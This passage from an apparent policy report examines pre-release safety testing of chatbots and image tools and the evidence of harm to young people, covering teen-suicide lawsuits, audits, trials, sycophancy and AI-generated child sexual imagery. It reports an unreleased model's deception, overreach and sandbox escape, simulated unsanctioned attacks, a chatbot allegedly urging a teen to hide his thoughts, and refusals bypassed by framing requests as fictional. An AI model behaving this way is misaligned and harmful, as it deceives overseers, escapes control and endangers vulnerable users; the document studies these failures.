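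After PIRG published its results, OpenAI cut off FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy suspended sales to carry out what it called a safety audit. FoloToy was selling Kumma again before the end of the month. Outsiders can't tell whether FoloToy assessed the bear badly before launch or didn't assess it at all. But PIRG's testers found the failures in conversations of no more than about an hour, so an afternoon of testing before launch might have been enough to catch them.

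### Releases that OpenAI held back

In 2026, by contrast, safety tests stopped at least one major release. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The model had also become more persistent at completing tasks. Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

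OpenAI gave up its launch date the day before its developer conference. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision seems to have delayed the company by only weeks.

OpenAI had shown earlier signs of caution. In August, it expanded the safety testing of a forthcoming Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, it paused the training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

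In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but thinks it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company. Jackson considers the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are, but notes that this would be an odd way to please investors, who had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Jackson also notes that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations run by Britain's AI Security Institute, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

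These delays are good evidence that a large developer can test a model, dislike the result and hold it back, but weaker evidence that it would do so over risks to children. OpenAI's stated reasons were deception, hacking and models acting without permission. A model could pass every test for those and still encourage a 13-year-old to confide in nobody else.

### How common is the pattern?

A handful of launches cannot show what companies usually do, particularly because reporters and lawyers look for failures. A company that tests a product carefully and launches it without incident attracts little attention. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides poor assessments that nobody has had reason to investigate. Even the ICO had to make a formal legal demand to get Snap's assessment, after Snap declined an informal request.

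Comparisons of many companies avoid some of this bias. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade leading developers for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, a D or lower. In the previous edition, that July, the institute found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks, such as helping with biological weapons.

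The experts rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will score badly. The grades also predate OpenAI's 2026 delays. The bigger gap for young users is that the index covers developers of the most advanced models and leaves out most firms that sell companion chatbots and toys.

The largest developers do test their models before release, so the premise is not literally true of them. The premise should instead be that companies have repeatedly given young people access to chatbots without first examining in any depth how long or intimate conversations might affect them. Snap's first assessment lacked that examination, and the available evidence suggests that the tests of GPT-4o and any checks FoloToy made did too. Meta's rules are a different case, because the company had considered such conversations and approved them.

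### Why companies hurry

Suppose two companies sell homework chatbots, and 100 schools will choose between them in September. If both launch on time, or both spend six more weeks testing, each wins 50 schools. If only one launches on time, it wins 80 and the other wins 20. Each company therefore does better by launching on time, whatever its rival does. It wins 80 schools instead of 50 if the rival waits, and 50 instead of 20 if the rival launches. So both launch without the extra testing and win 50 schools each, the same number as if both had waited, but the pupils get a less safe product.

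The example assumes that schools can't tell which chatbot is safer. If they could, the company that waited might win more than 20 of them. Real customers mostly can't tell either, and they can easily change products. Jackson reports that when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

OpenAI now makes a similar argument. It says that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and it has proposed common rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before going beyond agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In the example, neither company would lose any schools if a rule made both wait.

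Engagement targets give staff little reason to test for emotional dependence. If a company judges its staff by how many people return each day, a feature that brings a lonely boy back every evening would look like a success, and a safeguard that sends him to talk to his father like a loss. Finding dependence would mean giving up some of the growth that staff are supposed to deliver.

Some reporting suggests that such pressures are real. Two people told Reuters that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. According to the New York Times, the head of ChatGPT warned OpenAI's staff in October 2025 of exceptional competitive pressure, and the company's goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges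 that OpenAI designed GPT-4o's memory and its show of empathy to deepen users' dependence. The target for daily users doesn't prove that OpenAI intended this, though deeper dependence would help the company meet it.

Some executives also believe that early release is the best way to test a product. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying in February 2023, "You have to get it out and test it with people." Snap took a similar view that spring, telling the ICO that its assessment was a "live document" that it was still updating as it learned from the launch.

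Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity ought to discourage companies from releasing products before assessing their risks, but they often come so late that a manager who had a target to meet by December may have changed jobs. The Commissioner issued his preliminary notice seven months after Snap launched My AI, and the parents sued OpenAI fifteen months after it released GPT-4o.

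## Harm to young people from chatbots: what the evidence shows

The argument for building safety in before release needs evidence that chatbots have hurt young people, because skipping a test does no damage if the test would have found nothing. Families, campaigners and researchers have produced a good deal of evidence since 2024, but much of it cannot show what caused the harm.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
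|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | What a chatbot wrote to one young person | Whether that person would have come to harm anyway |
| Audit with test accounts | That a chatbot gives dangerous replies | How often real users get them, and what happens next |
| Company data | How many users are in distress | Why they are in distress |
| Survey | How users differ from non-users | Whether the chatbot or the trouble came first |
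| Randomised trial | The average effect on those who took part | Rare injuries, and effects on people outside the trial |

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion service where users chat with invented or famous figures. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, the company's two founders, and Google. She alleged that the characters had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, that he had withdrawn from ordinary life, and that the company had offered the product to minors without adequate safeguards.

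Character Technologies expressed sorrow and added safety features, but it fought the case. It argued that its chatbot was a service, not a product, and that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech. In 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned particular design features. She let the company invoke its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the ruling more broadly, as a rejection of the free-speech argument.

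In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

In the second case, the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, sued over GPT-4o. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, he started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry and chemistry, and by late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and anxious. When he later told it that he felt close only to it and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. His parents allege that it later gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a note. They say his use rose from a few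 dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

Among other things, the parents blame the written instructions OpenAI gave the model. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". The first change is easier to defend than the complaint suggests, since a flat refusal can leave a distressed teenager with nobody to talk to. But a model that has to keep talking about suicide also has to keep its replies safe for as long as the conversation lasts.

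OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* reports that, in a court filing of 25 November 2025, the company cited misuse of the product, Adam's existing risk factors, and Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company also says that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, consulted other sources, including a suicide forum, and got around the safeguards by pretending to ask on behalf of a fictional character. OpenAI says that he told ChatGPT he had reached out to his family and been ignored, and that ChatGPT advised him more than 100 times to consult crisis resources.

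Both sides can use that last figure, because it shows that the safeguard worked repeatedly and also that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times and then kept talking with him. OpenAI's count covers the whole period of his use, while the parents allege that by April he was having more than 300 chats in a single day.

### The coordinated cases in California

Other families sued OpenAI in several Californian courts. On 3 February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined 12 of the cases, including the Raines', and paused them all until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI supported combining the cases and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who had requested it described eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The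 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey, had also turned to ChatGPT for help, according to Fortune (2025).

In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon double to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering.

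The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service. If it is a product, the families can win by proving that a defect in it caused the harm, even if OpenAI was not careless. If it is a service, they will generally have to prove carelessness.

### Why a lawsuit does not establish cause

A complaint is one side's account, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote. OpenAI says the quotations in the Raine case need more context, and has given the court the full conversations under seal. The judge who let Garcia's claims proceed had to assume for that ruling that the alleged facts were true, and did not decide whether they were.

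The evidence does not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of lawsuits, because some filings repeat the same allegations. The request to coordinate the California cases and the Raines' complaint describe GPT-4o's features in the same words, including a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states also sued OpenAI, alleging that it made false claims of safety and that its models' flattery and imitation of emotion build dependence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

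A harder problem is that chatbot use before a suicide may be a coincidence. About 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, roughly 64% of the teenagers who die by suicide would still have used one, and some would have talked to it about dying. Showing that a chatbot caused a death would require knowing what would have happened to the same person without it.

Adam's parents say that his use of ChatGPT soared after OpenAI changed its instructions in February 2025, but the timing doesn't show what caused the increase. The change may have drawn him in, or he may have been getting worse for other reasons and turned to ChatGPT more often as a result. OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway. But the chatbot could still have harmed him, since a bad reply is most likely to hurt a teenager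 who is already at risk.

A California jury can find a company liable if its conduct was a substantial factor in a death, even if the death had other causes. The Habib case may test this rule differently from the Raine case, because the family's lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. But a verdict in either case would not show how many other young people had been harmed.

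The conversations are still valuable evidence. If the transcripts are accurate, they show that dangerous replies reached real children over months, which a laboratory test cannot establish.

### Audits with teenage test accounts

In an audit, adults pose as teenagers and record what a chatbot tells them. Common Sense Media carried out two of the best-known audits in 2025 with psychiatrists from Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford University's medical school. Common Sense Media rates products as minimal, moderate, high or unacceptable risk. An "unacceptable" rating is the reviewers' judgement that the danger to young people is too great, not a measured rate of injury.

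The first audit, in April 2025, covered the companion services Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. The testers found it easy to draw the companions into sexual role-play and to get dangerous advice from them. Common Sense Media rated such companions unacceptable for minors and recommended that nobody under 18 use them.

The second audit, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), examined a use of chatbots rather than a type of product. The testers talked with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI about 13 mental health conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. They used teenage accounts with protections switched on where the companies offered them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, offered none because it requires users to be adults. The psychiatrists based the scenarios on their own patients' conditions and had the imaginary teenagers hint at their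 troubles over many messages, as real teenagers often do.

The chatbots usually gave suitable replies to a single, explicit message, and their handling of suicide and self-harm had improved. They did much worse in long conversations, where they overlooked signs of hallucinations or disordered eating, got sidetracked, and offered general advice when they should have urged the teenager to find help. Common Sense Media rated their use as counsellors unacceptable overall. It scored this use as unacceptable on four of the eight principles behind the rating, including safety and effectiveness, and as high risk on the other four, including fairness and support for human connection. The same chatbot can be much less risky as a homework tutor.

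Common Sense Media overstates how common the danger is when it writes that "three in four teens use AI for companionship" and counts mental health support among the most common uses. Its own 2025 survey had found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, many out of curiosity or for fun, and that about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. In the Pew survey, 12% of teenagers had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

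Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. This could make it lenient, though it gave ChatGPT its worst rating for mental health support. It also campaigns for laws to protect children online, which could make it harsher. The specific failures it describes are better evidence than its overall rating.

For *Fake Friend*, published in August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: a girl with depression, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. They asked GPT-4o 20 set questions over about two hours. ChatGPT gave the first girl advice about self-harm within two minutes and wrote her a suicide plan after 65 minutes. After 25 minutes, it told the second girl how to hide her eating habits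 from her family. These timings come from Kaun (2026), who works for CCDH. When ChatGPT refused a question, the researchers could often get an answer by saying that it was for a friend or a presentation.

CCDH's overall figure is less certain. Kaun puts the share of harmful responses at 43%, but CCDH originally reported 53% of 1,200 responses. It collected these by repeatedly sending a set of prompts through OpenAI's API. The 43% may come from a later comparison with GPT-5, where Kaun gives it as the older model's score. The researchers chose questions that a chatbot should refuse, so neither number measures how likely a real teenager is to get a harmful reply.

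Chatbots sold as therapists have also failed such tests. Clark (2025) posed as distressed teenagers and proposed bad ideas to ten of these chatbots, and four endorsed at least half of the ideas, according to *The Rise of AI Companions*, a briefing from the Canadian children's hospital SickKids.

All these audits found hazards. No tester was hurt, and Common Sense Media acknowledges that it did not measure effects on teenagers' mental health or whether they would follow the advice. But the audits make the lawsuits more believable, because independent testers got the same kinds of replies that the families describe, including replies that got worse over long conversations.

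### Company data and surveys

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI estimated that another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It warned that its figures could change because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

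The estimate covers users of all ages and measures exposure, not harm. Some people in any population that large are thinking about suicide, so the figure could be just as high if ChatGPT only helped them. But given the estimate, a developer cannot argue that such conversations are too unusual to prepare for.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 replied as intended in 91% of its test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for the test, so the number of people who got a bad reply each week is probably lower than 108,000, which is 9% of the 1.2 million. Outsiders cannot calculate the true number.

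*Are Lonely Youngsters Turning to Chatbots for Companionship?* (Herbener and Damholdt, 2025) reports a survey of 1,599 Danish high-school students. Those who turned to chatbots for friendly or supportive conversation were lonelier and felt less supported by other people than those who did not use chatbots. Loneliness may have led them to chatbots, as the title suggests. The chatbots may also have made them lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new school, may explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

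Surveying the same people twice helps show whether dependence on AI leads to mental health problems or follows from them. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) did this with 3,843 Chinese adolescents in *AI Technology Panic*. Those with more mental health problems in the first survey were more likely to depend on AI by the second, but dependence on AI in the first survey did not predict more mental health problems later. This is evidence against the simplest claim that chatbots cause mental health problems in teenagers. However, the questionnaire asked about AI in general, which includes far more than chatbots, and an average result could hide serious harm to a few adolescents.

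### What randomised trials have found

Researchers can settle what came first by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week study of 981 adults by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Each person used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose.

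The conditions that participants were assigned to had fairly small and mixed effects. For example, people assigned to talk about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, than people who could choose any topic. The most widely quoted finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants decided how long to spend beyond the five minutes, so although the trial was randomised, this finding is no better evidence of cause than a survey would be. Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether they would have been better off without it.

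Other experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The longest of these experiments lasted a week. The results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, because a chatbot could make people feel less lonely for an evening but more lonely after a year of heavy use.

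Trials of this size can't detect the worst harms. If none of 981 people suffers a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330. An injury that affects 1 user in 100,000 would probably not occur even once in ten such trials. Researchers also cannot ethically assign suicidal 13-year-olds to a chatbot that might endanger them. Better evidence could come from changes that companies make anyway. For instance, when Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, researchers with the right data could have compared users just above and just below the age limit.

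Companies rarely share such data. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, says that governments and independent researchers have to collect their own data slowly and indirectly. It finds "little scientific evidence supporting generalizable, population-level, causal connections" between chatbots' design features and emotional harm, partly because the technology is new and partly because many other things influence people's lives. It also finds growing evidence of a correlation between chatbot use and such harm. The commission's staff still recommend legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm and, in the staff's view, companies have not shown enough commitment to safety on their own.

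### How a chatbot could do harm

Suppose the boy with the homework chatbot types at midnight that his friends have always hated him. A friend might tell him he is exaggerating. The chatbot agrees that he deserves better, says it understands, and asks whether he wants to talk about it. The next evening it brings up the quarrel again. Each reply seems kind, but after a month he may be more convinced that his friends have wronged him and less likely to call anyone.

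The tendency to agree is called *sycophancy*. It arises partly from training, because people who rate sample replies tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was an extreme case. OpenAI said that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably made the model more sycophantic.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomly gave about 1,600 people either flattering or more critical AI replies about conflicts with others, some from their own lives. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The participants were adults with ordinary quarrels, so the study supports one step of the midnight example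 but provides no evidence about suicide.

Human-like talk makes it easier to treat a chatbot as a friend. In *"I Am Here for You"*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two versions of a chatbot's conversation about an everyday social problem. One version spoke warmly and promised support, while the other made clear that it was a machine. The children more often preferred the warm version and rated it more trustworthy and emotionally closer, though no more helpful. Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. The children only read the conversations, but the results suggest a warm style appeals most to children who are already struggling.

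Chatbots' memory and constant availability give these effects time to build up. Common Sense Media argues that a chatbot that recalls earlier confidences creates a false sense of an ongoing relationship with a therapist. Unlike a friend, a chatbot can reply at any hour, and it often ends its reply with another question. In a Harvard working paper that SickKids cites, De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure to stay, such as guilt.

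There are good reasons to expect adolescents to be more susceptible. Teenagers are unusually sensitive to social approval while their self-control is still developing, and younger children are less likely to challenge a chatbot's answers or notice its mistakes than a person's, according to SickKids. But much of the research on teenagers' sensitivity to approval did not involve chatbots, so applying it to chatbot use is an inference. JCOTS found documented harm among both adults and minors, but little research on minors specifically. Three of the five people whose deaths are mentioned in the original request to coordinate the California cases were adults.

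### Young people who say chatbots helped

In the RAND survey, about 93% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called the advice somewhat or very helpful. Teenagers who cannot afford a therapist or are afraid to tell an adult might otherwise get no advice.

However, users' satisfaction with a chatbot is weak evidence that it helps them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies as better, even though those replies made them less willing to repair their relationships. A teenager might call a chatbot helpful because it gave good advice or because it took their side.

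Some users credit chatbots with saving their lives. In *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. As with the claims in the lawsuits, these accounts may be right, but nobody knows what the students would have done without the chatbot. People it had harmed or disappointed were also less likely to still be using it at the time of the survey.

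The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, those with access to it had improved considerably more than those on a waiting list. Clinicians had helped write the conversations used to train it, and staff watched for dangerous messages throughout the trial and stepped in when necessary, protections that a 13-year-old confiding in a homework chatbot does not have.

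## Sexual images of children made with AI tools

When someone uses an AI tool to turn a girl's school photograph into a nude picture, the picture is itself the abuse. Cause is harder to prove with a chatbot, because whether its reply injures a teenager depends on what the teenager does next. Image generators mostly don't present that difficulty. British law makes it a crime to create, possess or share child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including realistic computer-generated images.

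The girl in the picture may never have used the tool. An age limit, parental controls on her phone and lessons in digital literacy can't protect her, because somebody else typed the request. She may also get none of the tool's benefits, so the benefits to other people do little to make up for the harm to her. Once the picture is in a group chat, the company can't get the copies back, even if it repairs the tool within an hour.

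Delaying release to add safeguards also has fewer drawbacks here. Legitimate users lose nothing if a tool cannot make sexual images of children, although a poorly designed safeguard may also block a mother's beach photographs or a medical illustration.

The case is less direct when the child in the image doesn't exist. However, according to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders often use AI to depict real children, including children they know, and use the images for grooming and blackmail. More material may also make it harder to identify real victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, found a web page linking to AI models that offenders had adapted to depict 128 named victims of earlier abuse.

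### Grok's image-editing tool

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on X, Musk's social network. On 29 December 2025, X added a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. SpaceDaily reported that a user needed only a photograph and a short request such as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the results on X, so a single request could make and publish an image.

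Within a week, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) had analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the 2% includes 18-year-olds and non-sexual images.

Two larger estimates followed on 22 January. The New York Times (2026) estimated that 1.8 million posts, or at least 41% of the total, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that tested ChatGPT with invented 13-year-olds, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days.

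Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's table, in which 101 of those images appeared to show children. Scaling up from the sample gives an estimate of 23,338 such images among all those Grok made in that period.

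Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. The estimate is also uncertain because software can misclassify a young-looking adult as a child. In addition, a sexualised picture, such as one of a child in a bikini, does not always meet the legal definition of CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence by claiming that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. But even if CCDH's estimate were ten times too high, Grok would still have generated more than 2,000 sexualised images of children in less than two weeks.

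X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. That probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. Under further restrictions on 14 January, Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, and Grok would block new images of real people in such clothing where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

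The restrictions left gaps. Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people in images. The IWF had already linked that app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said those people had not consented.

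X needed only 16 days to introduce its main restriction, so it probably could have had one ready at launch. An employee could have tested Grok without a photograph of a child, by uploading a picture of herself and asking the tool to undress it. She could have learned within minutes that it would do this to a real person.

### Two unfinished investigations

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X sent it a risk assessment report before deploying them, as EU law requires for features with a critical impact on a platform's risks. The Commission said in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks from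 Grok "seem to have materialised". It has not found that X failed to meet these obligations, and by 3 December it had not decided the case.

Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under the same law and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. If she is right, the omission is a more basic failing than Snap's hurried work on My AI, though X might have an internal assessment that it has not published. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

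Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its own case on 12 January. In February it announced that its researchers would test Grok on X from accounts Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026).

In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include assessing the risk of such content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that Ofcom set aside X's duties to children without making any finding on them. By then X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography, though Ofcom said this was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet issued even a provisional finding. It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

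Both investigations have now lasted more than ten months, while Grok made the images CCDH counted in 11 days.

### Reports and victims

American technology companies must report CSAM they find on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

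Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in material it had collected to train AI models. These reports were linked to AI because of where Amazon found the images, which may not have been made with AI. The figures therefore do not show that AI-generated CSAM grew more than two-hundredfold.

A report to NCMEC may concern one file or many, and several reports may concern the same image. A company that checks more of its data, or lets users upload pictures for the first time, will usually report more. OpenAI made 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Between those periods, ChatGPT gained many users and people uploaded more images. Totals can also fall for administrative reasons. NCMEC's count of all reports dropped from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly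 because it began letting companies combine reports about a single widely shared incident.

The IWF, by contrast, has analysts check each report and counts those confirmed to contain or link to abuse material. A report is usually of a web page, which may hold one picture or thousands. The British factsheet gives 311,610 confirmed reports for 2025, 7% more than in 2024.

The IWF's figures for AI videos are more informative, because analysts have looked at each one. They identified 3,443 in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Extra searching by analysts is unlikely to explain so large a rise in a year when video generators improved greatly. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category.

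Surveys come closer to counting victims. Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight knew someone who had been targeted with a fake nude image, and about one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

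The 15% is the share of students who know of a case, which can be much higher than the share who are victims. If a boy makes one picture of one girl in a school of 1,000 and everyone hears of it, all 1,000 students know of a case. Thorn's one in 17 is the better guide to how many young people are victims, although it leaves out those who never discovered that someone had made a picture of them.

In February 2026, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published a much larger estimate, that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. UNICEF scaled this total up from survey answers, so its accuracy depends on how well the children interviewed represent all children in those countries.

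### Removing abuse images from training data

Image generators learn from huge collections of captioned pictures. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to such pictures. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of leading to CSAM. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

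Thiel relied largely on *hash matching*, in which software reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already identified. This let him search without looking at the pictures. But hash matching finds only known images, and many of the links no longer worked, so 3,226 is probably an undercount.

The entries made up less than one in a million of the links. Their presence doesn't prove that Stable Diffusion learned to make abuse images from them, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if its developer has removed every abuse image from the training data.

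LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it at once. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with help from the IWF and other child-protection groups. The cleanup did not change models already trained on the old list. Runway, a company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, took down its copy that month, but people who had downloaded the model could keep using and sharing it.

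Amazon's reports suggest that at least one large developer now screens its data before training. But according to Bloomberg, Amazon did not tell NCMEC where the material came from, so investigators could do little to find the children or the people responsible.

### Training, filters and distribution

Because models can combine what they learn, developers also have to keep sexual content and images of children apart in training. A company can leave all pornography out of the training data or, if the model is meant to make adult content, leave out pictures of children. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, tried the first approach with version 2.0 in 2022. Its filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and within weeks the company relaxed it in the next version. Many users stayed with version 1.5.

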